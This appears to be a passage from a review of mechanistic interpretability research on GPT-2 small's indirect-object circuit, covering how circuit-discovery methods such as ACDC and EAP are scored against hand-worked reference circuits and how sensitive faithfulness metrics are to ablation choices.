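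Wang and colleagues say that backup heads take over copying only when the regular name movers are missing, and suggest that the model learned this from dropout during training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the heads switch on in this way. They gradually moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards their values on a sentence with the two names swapped, and measured the contribution of ten later heads at each step. If a head switches on when the name movers fail, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. In seven of the ten heads, it instead rose in roughly a straight line from the start. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

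This is convincing for some heads, but not for the whole class. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, responded most strongly, with a slope seven times that of the next head. Only four of the original eight backup heads followed the line. Two of the others, 10.1 and 10.6, did not measurably respond, though they are among the heads that most resemble name movers. With another set of reference values, all ten heads passed the test, but the line predicted new measurements less well. Ahmad and colleagues also count head 11.6 as a backup name mover from the published circuit, although the original list doesn't include it.

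### A negative head with a more general job

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a function unrelated to indirect objects. Conmy had also worked on the IOI paper.

They call this behaviour *copy suppression*. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so the head suppresses it too, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

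Part of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7 per cent, a prediction of a token matches that same token in the text better than it matches any other. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output distribution moved:

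share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9 per cent, but it depends on the measure: copy suppression explains only 45 per cent of the absolute changes in loss that the head causes. A high score is also less distinctive than it seems, because versions of the test that kept only half of the mechanism explained more than 50 per cent for many other heads. The weights and the examples are better evidence. In a sample of the cases where the head helped the model most, 80 per cent met the researchers' definition of copy suppression.

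In a further check on the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from three-name sentences, and those heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". The negative heads therefore depend on the name movers' predictions, which explains why they become less negative when the name movers are removed. The researchers attribute 39 per cent of the compensation to the two negative heads. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers copy it and more when the name movers don't.

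Under the new account, head 10.7 may still help the model hedge. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, as expected if the head helps with hedging. McDougall and colleagues offer hedging as one of three theories about why training produces such heads. Copy suppression describes what the head does, and a method that described 10.7 as "suppressing repeated predictions" would be more accurate than one that repeated the 2022 label.

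### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by comparing F(C), the mean logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, with F(M), the mean logit difference of the full model. Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. They report a gap of 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. However, an appendix table gives the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, which would be only 74 per cent. Others have since re-tested the 87 per cent figure.

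Backup heads make faithfulness insufficient on its own. If a model contains two independent mechanisms for a task and either is enough, a circuit with one of them will be faithful but will leave out half of what the model uses. The researchers therefore define *completeness* by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

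|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where C∖K is the circuit without K. If the circuit has left out a second mechanism, the full model will cope with the damage and the circuit will not.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so the team tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes, such as all the name movers, had small scores. The team then built sets one head at a time, each time adding whichever of ten randomly chosen heads increased the score most. This search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit clearly failed the test. One of these sets contains a previous-token head, two induction heads and two name movers. Because the sets mix classes in this way, the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

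*Minimality* is meant to exclude irrelevant heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head passed, as removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, but some only just did. Once all the name movers and negative heads have been removed, removing head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The measure also ignores the direction of the change. Name mover 9.6 passes because removing it after the other two raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although removing a name mover would be expected to lower it.

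The researchers also tested a simpler circuit, removing the negative, backup and fuzzy heads to leave 13 of the 26. The paper's faithfulness score measures the gap between a circuit's performance and the whole model's, and this gap is 0.1 for the smaller circuit and 0.46 for the full one. The smaller circuit does worse on completeness when heads are removed at random or a whole class at a time, but about as badly as the full circuit under the step-by-step search. Half of the published circuit is therefore there for completeness. If a new method omits the 13 heads that the researchers removed, it may still have found the part that does the task in the intact model, even though it recovers only half of the reference answer.

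### Problems with two of the definitions

The formal definitions of completeness and minimality don't always match their descriptions in words. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, published a counterexample in a blog post. Their toy model adds together the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly, and the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing just one of the constant nodes makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

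The circuit with all three nodes passes every test. Each constant node counts as necessary because removing it alone does damage. But the circuit with only A also passes, so the larger one isn't minimal in any ordinary sense. The IOI result has the same weakness, since it shows that each head matters under some ablation, but not that every group of heads does.

Under the definition of completeness, an unfaithful circuit is always incomplete, because the set K can be empty and the incompleteness score is then the faithfulness gap. In the toy model, the circuit with A and +1 is incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete. The definition also does not involve adding components to the circuit, although completeness is supposed to show whether any are missing.

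The result can depend on how finely researchers divide the network. If −1 and +1 count as a single node, that node is unnecessary, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. A version of the IOI circuit that passes when researchers divide the network into heads could therefore fail when they divide it into edges.

Two later papers refine the definitions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with one essential component and others that cancel in pairs. One kind requires that no faithful circuit have fewer components, which would exclude the three-node circuit above. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures completeness by removing the circuit and checking how badly the rest of the network performs. If either of two components can produce the output without the other, the circuit must include both,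 because the one left behind would still produce it, whereas if the output needs both, including one is enough. By this standard, a circuit would still have to include backup heads that can replace the name movers, but Niels and Iván note that one can argue for or against requiring them.

### A prediction, and the missing MLP layers

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something, so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred "John" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent, and the mean logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" in only 0.4 per cent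 of cases, so the added length did not cause the errors.

This supports the claim about duplicate detection, though the researchers admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. It also shows a limit of the three-step procedure, which would discard both names and leave nothing to output. The model still ranked "Mary" above the other name in more than three quarters of cases, and the published account doesn't explain how.

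All the tests of the circuit leave the MLP layers intact, so the reported 87 per cent is the performance of 26 attention heads together with all 12 MLP layers. When the researchers ablated the MLP layers one at a time, only the first had a large effect. Ablating all the others together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, which means the wrong name scored higher than the right one. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the first layer matters for any task because later layers in GPT-2 small seem to identify each token more from its output than from the original embedding. Deleting the embedding after that layer slightly improves the model's predictions. Nobody has given a comparable account of what the other 11 layers do for IOI.

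## How are new methods scored against these circuits?

Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit together with the tests it had failed. Within a year, researchers were using it as a reference answer for new methods. Conmy and colleagues were the first to use the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits together in this way, testing a search algorithm by checking how much of each published circuit it found. Conmy had co-authored the IOI paper, and Heimersheim, another member of the team, had co-authored the Docstring analysis. Later papers have copied the procedure, and some now treat agreement with a published circuit as proof that a method works.

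### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it. They then decide which components count as nodes. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly to find which connections matter. The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step.

ACDC starts with the whole network as its circuit and works backwards from the output:

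1. Take the next node, starting with the output.
2. Pick one edge into that node, and replace what the edge carries with its value on a comparison prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour.
3. Measure how much further this moves the circuit's output from the full model's.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then go on to the next node.

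The measure in the third step is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. The method removes an edge if its removal raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if its removal raises the divergence to 0.20. A larger τ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

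ACDC handles redundancy badly. If either of two heads can do a job without the other, removing the first one tested changes little, so ACDC deletes it and then has to keep the second. Which head it keeps depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case. The IOI reference answer deliberately includes backup heads, so this kind of search will tend to score lower for omitting them.

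### Precision, recall and the ROC curve

Conmy and colleagues score a search as a classification problem in which edges in the published circuit are positives and all other edges are negatives. The same calculation works for attention heads, where the numbers are easier to follow.

A method might return 40 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 20 of which are among the 26 in the IOI circuit. Its *precision*, the share of the heads it returned that are in the circuit, is 20/40, or 50 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of the circuit's heads that it found, is 20/26, or 77 per cent. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of the 118 heads outside the circuit that it wrongly included, is 20/118, or 17 per cent.

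If later experiments show that 8 of the 20 "false positives" belong in the circuit, the reference grows to 34 heads and the method has found 28 of them. Its precision rises to 70 per cent and its recall to 82 per cent, although its output is the same as before. A rival method that returned exactly the original 26 heads would drop from 100 to 76 per cent recall, because it missed the same 8 heads as the original reference.

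Most methods have a setting, such as τ, that makes the circuit larger or smaller, so a single score depends on that setting. Conmy and colleagues therefore try many settings and plot recall against the false-positive rate as an *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under the curve is 1 for a method that perfectly separates the edges in the reference circuit from the rest, and about 0.5 for one that picks edges at random.

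"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with adapted versions of two older techniques. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) ranks components by an importance score computed from gradients. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve for edges. The first three columns of numbers use KL divergence and resampling ablation. The last two are for ACDC only, and each changes one of those two choices.

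| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC with the task's own metric | ACDC with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks in the standard setting. With each task's own metric, it ranks below the other two methods on IOI and Greater-Than, and does worse than chance on Greater-Than. When ACDC used the logit difference on IOI, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that hurts the right answer improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

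The areas under the curve also make the recovered circuits look more accurate than they are. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges out of about 32,000, so even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong edges. A method with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would look good on the curve, but it would return about 830 edges from the reference and more than 1,500 others, a precision of about 35 per cent.

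Conmy and colleagues expected the published circuits they used as reference answers to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, and wrote that "our 'ground-truth' is not 100% reliable". The paper's best-known claim avoids some of this problem because it is narrower. In one run on Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. That is perfect precision, but it doesn't show how much of the published circuit the 68 edges cover.

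### Tasks with and without an answer key

The paper scores results on five tasks, each against a known circuit. Three are the hand-analysed cases in the table, and the other two are small programs that Tracr compiled into weights. The correct circuits for the compiled programs are known with certainty, so a bad score can only come from the method or its settings. ACDC did badly on both programs with resampling ablation but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation.

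For the sixth task, induction, Conmy and colleagues measured how closely each circuit reproduced a small model's output and how many edges it needed, rather than comparing it with a published circuit. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on earlier work being correct or complete. ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits of more than 20 edges. The team also ran the methods on reset versions of the networks, a check that comparison with a published circuit can't provide. HISP and Subnetwork Probing were somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. In an appendix, examples of ACDC's output contain the two induction heads and the previous-token head that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified in the same model.

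### Turning heads into edges

Scoring by edges requires a list of edges in a form that software can use, which the IOI paper doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues listed heads, the token positions where they act, and the connections between classes of heads, so anyone building a benchmark has to convert this information into edges.

The finding that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries is hard to translate into individual edges. Connecting each of the four S-inhibition heads to each of the three name movers gives 12 edges, but the experiments behind the finding patched the name movers' queries together, so they don't show that all 12 connections matter. Path patching also leaves the MLP layers active, so one arrow in the published diagram could stand for a direct edge, a route through one or more MLP layers, or both. A graph with one node per head also leaves out word positions,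 so a method gets credit for finding an S-inhibition head even if it picked that head for something the head does at an unrelated word.

Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, whereas Geng and colleagues use 963. Even if the longer list contains every edge in the shorter one, a method that reproduced the shorter list exactly would get only 93 per cent recall against the longer one. Head lists vary too. CircuitKIT, a 2026 toolkit, counts 15 "canonical" IOI heads instead of 26. A score for "recovering the IOI circuit" therefore means little unless readers know which list was used.

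### Recovery as evidence that a method works

Some methods depend on the answer key more than ACDC does. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, look for circuits without ablating anything. They run GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences and on sentences with a third name, and record each head's output. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that compresses each output into a few active features and reconstructs it from them. The most active feature serves as a code for that output. A head's score is the share of its codes that occur only on the ordinary sentences:

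u = (codes found only on ordinary sentences) / (all codes the head uses)

If a head uses ten codes and four of them occur only on ordinary sentences, its score u is 0.4. The heads with the highest scores form the circuit. An edge-level version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads.

The method typically takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. It beat ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP on the area under the ROC curve for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, except that ACDC did better on Docstring at the level of edges. It also found the negative name movers. This is impressive for such a simple procedure, but a head can respond differently to two kinds of sentence without affecting the answer, so much of the evidence that the selected heads matter comes from their match with the published circuits. That evidence isn't fully independent, because Wang and colleagues also used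 sentences with a third name for comparison. A head that reacts strongly to the third name has a good chance of being both selected by the method and included in their circuit.

*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for recovery, calling the IOI circuit a "reliable reference" and saying that recovering more of it "increases the credibility" of the circuits the method finds elsewhere. The method learns whether each attention head and MLP neuron is unimportant, passes information on or transforms it. The researchers report the percentage of the IOI circuit that each method recovers when allowed to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. S³martCirc recovers more than most of its rivals and about as much as activation patching.

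These percentages measure recall alone, and the budgets are generous. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a list of all of them would fit within 150 nodes and recover the entire IOI circuit. Activation patching's strong result is also unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit with a form of patching.

The comparison with the acronym circuit shows how a reference can support a method whatever the result. S³martCirc found four of the eight published heads. Zheng and colleagues count its labels for two of these as correct, because it marked a previous-token head as passing information on and a letter mover as transforming it. Earlier work had described the other two heads as able to play either of two roles, but S³martCirc gave each only one label. Zheng and colleagues explain this as a difference in what the two approaches measure rather than an error. That may be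 right, but then the two matching labels deserve the same caution. The acronym circuit is also a weak test of the method's two categories, because Zheng and colleagues had used it, along with the IOI circuit, to motivate them.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, states the argument for recovery most directly. He uses reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the model's output close to the original. After training on variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the program searches for circuits on seven new tasks without further training. Six of these tasks have published components to compare with. The program's circuits contain all the published components for four of the six, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. Khadka argues that recovering these components shows that the circuit "captures the real mechanism", because people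 found them without using his reward.

The component counts are easier to achieve than they look because the circuits are large. The subject-verb agreement circuit has 480 edges. Each attention head has between 412 and 434 of the graph's roughly 32,500 edges, so 480 edges chosen at random would include at least one from any given head more than 99 per cent of the time. If one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, a random circuit would do about as well as the trained program. A stricter rule, such as requiring a path through the head from input to output, would make recovery harder, but the results table has no random comparison for this column.

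Khadka's other checks are more convincing because they don't depend on a published answer. Removing the program's circuits destroys the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size fail to reproduce it. His tests leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, and the program could handle only 3,000.

A method can also fail to match a reference for more than one reason. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the node scoring that Conmy and colleagues introduced, and reports that its method does better than the alternatives on IOI but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. The paper suggests that Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. An incomplete reference circuit could also lower the score, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

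### Why modular addition doesn't fit

ACDC, the autoencoder method, S³martCirc and MechRL were not tested on modular addition, even though it has one of the most detailed reference answers. Conmy and colleagues mention it only as an example of a small model that researchers have explained on all its inputs. It was probably left out because these methods return only components or edges, which explain almost nothing about how a one-layer network adds.

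A test on modular addition would have to score something else. It could score the key frequencies, but then each training run would need its own answer key. It could instead score how the network combines a with b, but researchers still dispute how this happens. *Grokking Can Be Steered* and *The Discrete-Log Clock* use the published account to interpret new networks, not to grade interpretability methods.

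### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Hand-worked circuits are still worth using to score methods because people found them before the new methods existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to make a particular method look good. Once someone has listed a circuit's components, scoring only requires counting the overlap. Overlap can also catch omissions that improve a faithfulness score. For example, the IOI circuit scored better on faithfulness when reduced to a 13-head version without its negative and backup heads, so a test of faithfulness alone would give a method no credit for finding those heads.

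But a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference and still not work. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied this with *edge attribution patching* (EAP), a fast approximation to patching every edge. Hanna had earlier co-written the Greater-Than analysis. For an edge from u to v, EAP multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the slope of the loss at v:

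score = (z′ − z)·∇L

Here z is u's output on the original prompt and z′ is its output on the comparison prompt. The estimate fails when the slope is flat at the original prompt but steep on the way to the comparison prompt, because an important edge then gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' improved version, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the slope over several points between the two prompts; they used five.

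Both methods found circuits with high node overlap with the hand-worked ones. On IOI, though, their faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from full activation patching quickly passed 0.8. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP, unlike the other methods, did not highly rank the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. The circuit can't do the task without this edge, but leaving out a single edge hardly changes an overlap score.

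Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, however, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Overlap is therefore informative when it is very high or very low, but much less so in between, where many new methods score. These comparisons were between tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons between a method and a reference.

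The opposite case is a circuit that works but has little overlap with the reference. In Khadka's results, ACDC found an IOI circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90 and only 211 edges. Even if all of those edges were in the 1,041-edge reference, its recall would be just 20 per cent.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, reports both kinds of score for six methods run on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table shows how many of the paper's 15 canonical heads are among each method's 15 highest-ranked components, and how well the method's circuit performs with everything outside it patched or zeroed. A performance score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

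| Method | Canonical heads found | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

Seth and colleagues emphasise CD-T, a method that tracks how much each component contributes to the prediction. It scores well on both faithfulness tests, yet none of its top 15 components is a canonical head. Those 15 include all twelve of the model's MLP layers, and the answer key contains only attention heads, so at most three could have matched. The faithfulness scores also apply to a larger circuit than the top 15, which may include some canonical heads at lower ranks. CD-T's result is better evidence that the answer key omits the MLP layers than that the model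 has a second, unrelated mechanism.

Comparing the three EAP methods is fairer, because they differ only in how they average the slope. EAP-GP, which takes a curved path between the two prompts, finds the most canonical heads but has by far the lowest faithfulness under zero ablation. All three methods have perfect faithfulness under patching. Faithfulness is therefore also an imperfect measure, since the choice of ablation can change which method looks best.

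Some recent papers use measures other than overlap. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) evaluates its IOI circuits by how faithfulness changes with circuit size, using measures from the MIB benchmark. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the hand-worked IOI circuit and circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and a third method explain the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The model, GPT-2 small, made 884 mistakes on the 100,000 test sentences.

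Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even for the same method and task. ACDC had an area of 0.869 on IOI in its own paper but found only 2 of 15 heads in CircuitKIT's test. Seth and colleagues attribute the low count to converting ACDC's variable number of edges into a fixed number of nodes. IBCircuit did best on IOI in its own paper and found 5 of 15 heads in CircuitKIT's test. When Zheng and colleagues ran IBCircuit on the same task and model, the nodes it selected didn't form a connected circuit.

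## Does the indirect-object circuit reproduce what GPT-2 small does?

Scoring a method against the IOI circuit makes sense only if the circuit behaves like GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' main evidence for this is that their 26 heads recover 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Several groups have since tested the same circuit with other ablations, sentences and measures. Their results confirm that these heads matter for the task but also show that the circuit often disagrees with the model, sometimes because the circuit gets the answer right and the model doesn't.

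### One circuit, many scores

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make choices that the circuit doesn't determine. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six. The table shows each one with the option used for the 87 per cent figure.

| Choice | Some of the options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP layers, single neurons, learned features | Heads |
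| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's activation, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or those the account specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to an altered one | Remove |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then varied these choices for the IOI circuit.

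Ablating edges instead of heads changed the result substantially. Wang and colleagues describe heads joined by particular connections, but they tested the circuit by ablating heads, which leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact. Ablating edges removes the connections that aren't part of their description, so it tests their hypothesis more directly. At the token positions they specify, this test gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit must be missing something that reduces the separation in the whole model.

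The score also fell when the researchers used activations from other sentences instead of means, although the drop was statistically significant only for heads. It fell again when they ignored token positions. The score was higher when "John" came before "Mary" in the opening clause, and it rose steadily with the number of comparison sentences used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

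*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scores the same 26 heads on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component ablated. The circuit scores 0.956 when ablation uses means over 128 comparison sentences per template, and 0.644 when it uses resampling. Someone who had seen only the second score would probably have kept looking for missing heads.

The score also depends on whether one averages over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues average first, which gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gives substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

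The Docstring circuit is just as sensitive to how it is tested. Heimersheim and Janiak resampled whole heads at all token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Limiting the heads to their specified positions also changed the scores considerably, and some were low enough to suggest that the circuit does important computation at positions the published account leaves out.

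### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts isn't enough to define a correct circuit. Their clearest example is a small program, compiled into weights by Tracr, that computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An attention head uses one edge from the input only for each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge essential.

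This explains ACDC's poor results on the compiled programs under resampling. Conmy and colleagues searched with resampling but scored the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues scored against the circuit that resampling requires, ACDC and edge-based versions of the two competing methods all recovered it perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depended on the ablation, even though the network's weights were known.

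They apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still works under it must include the mechanism that supplies this information. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A method that searches with one type of ablation can therefore disagree with a reference answer found with another, even if neither is wrong.

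The argument is convincing for information that stays constant across prompts, but it doesn't account for all the variation in the scores. Averaging over 128 comparison sentences instead of seven also affects the result, as does dividing before averaging, and neither choice changes the task.

### What averages hide

Even when the ablation and the formula are held fixed, the IOI circuit's score varies widely between sentences. Miller and colleagues report an interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores, of up to 50 percentage points. A few sentences score tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes probably reflect the formula more than the circuit, since dividing by a model logit difference close to zero can produce almost any percentage. The wide interquartile range is harder to dismiss. If high and low scores cancel, the average can look good even though the circuit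 matches the model on few individual sentences.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which a published circuit diverges most from its model. In two Docstring examples, the circuit's top answer comes from the other prompt, which supplied the replacement activations. In the first, the next argument to document is "node". The full model ranks "node" first by a wide margin, while the circuit ranks "file" first and "node" third. "File" is an argument only in the other prompt. In the second, the model correctly gives "names" and the circuit gives "image".

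These are ordinary prompts for the task. The circuit's mistakes on them suggest that components outside the circuit influence the answer, since replacing those components' activations is enough to produce a wrong one. The mistakes also show how resampling can be a harsher test than mean ablation, since it can supply a specific wrong answer where a mean supplies a blend of many.

### Six circuits and three ideals

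A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The test allows anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- *Independence*: after removal of the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
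- *Minimality*: every edge should matter more than an edge added at random. To set this standard, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record how much the score changes.

They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four hand-worked circuits. They used resampling for three of the hand-worked circuits and zero ablation for the fourth, induction.

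| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

The Docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text says the circuit is minimal, but an appendix says fewer than half of its edges stand out from random ones.

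Failing these tests is less damaging than the table suggests. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model does better and ignores by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse than the model on every input would fail completely. Passing the independence test can also mean little, because a circuit passes if the researchers fail to detect a relationship, and they did not study how often their tests miss a real one. The induction data contain only 40 sequences of text, which may have made a relationship hard to detect.

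The 24 per cent for IOI also seems to conflict with the edge scores above 100 per cent that Miller and colleagues found. This is probably because Shi and colleagues took their set-up from Conmy and colleagues, who resample and do not distinguish token positions. Miller and colleagues found that both choices lower the score.

The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first and could delete about 20 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had reported that all 26 heads pass the minimality test they used. Both results can be true because a head can matter even if some of its edges do not.

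Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, which favour the published circuits. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, although it has only about 3 per cent of the edges in the graph that Conmy and colleagues use. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size, whether drawn from the whole model or only from outside the circuit. Under resampling, however, ablating the entire model did less damage on IOI than ablating the circuit alone, so the researchers warn against judging a circuit by how much damage its ablation does.

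### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step procedure discards any repeated name, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had tried such sentences on the full model, and Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tried them on the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "DoubleIO" format adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause and has John give the drink in a second sentence. "TripleIO" also adds "Mary sat on a bench" before that last sentence. The table gives the mean logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

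| Format | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra sentences make the task harder for the model but barely affect the circuit, which gets nearly every answer right. This result comes from the experimenters' choice of which position to preserve. The circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads detect repeated names, and the published account keeps these heads active only at the second "John", since no other name repeats in the original sentences. In a DoubleIO sentence "Mary" repeats too, but mean ablation removes that signal. The circuit is left with only the signal that "John" repeats, so it avoids "John" every time.

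Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 Hacking*, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject's name, and traced it through individual heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

Nainani and colleagues also looked for circuits that describe the model better on these sentences. They started from the published circuit and restored connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary", adding 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The logit differences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, a little under 80 per cent of the model's. Both new circuits keep all 26 original heads, which they present as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

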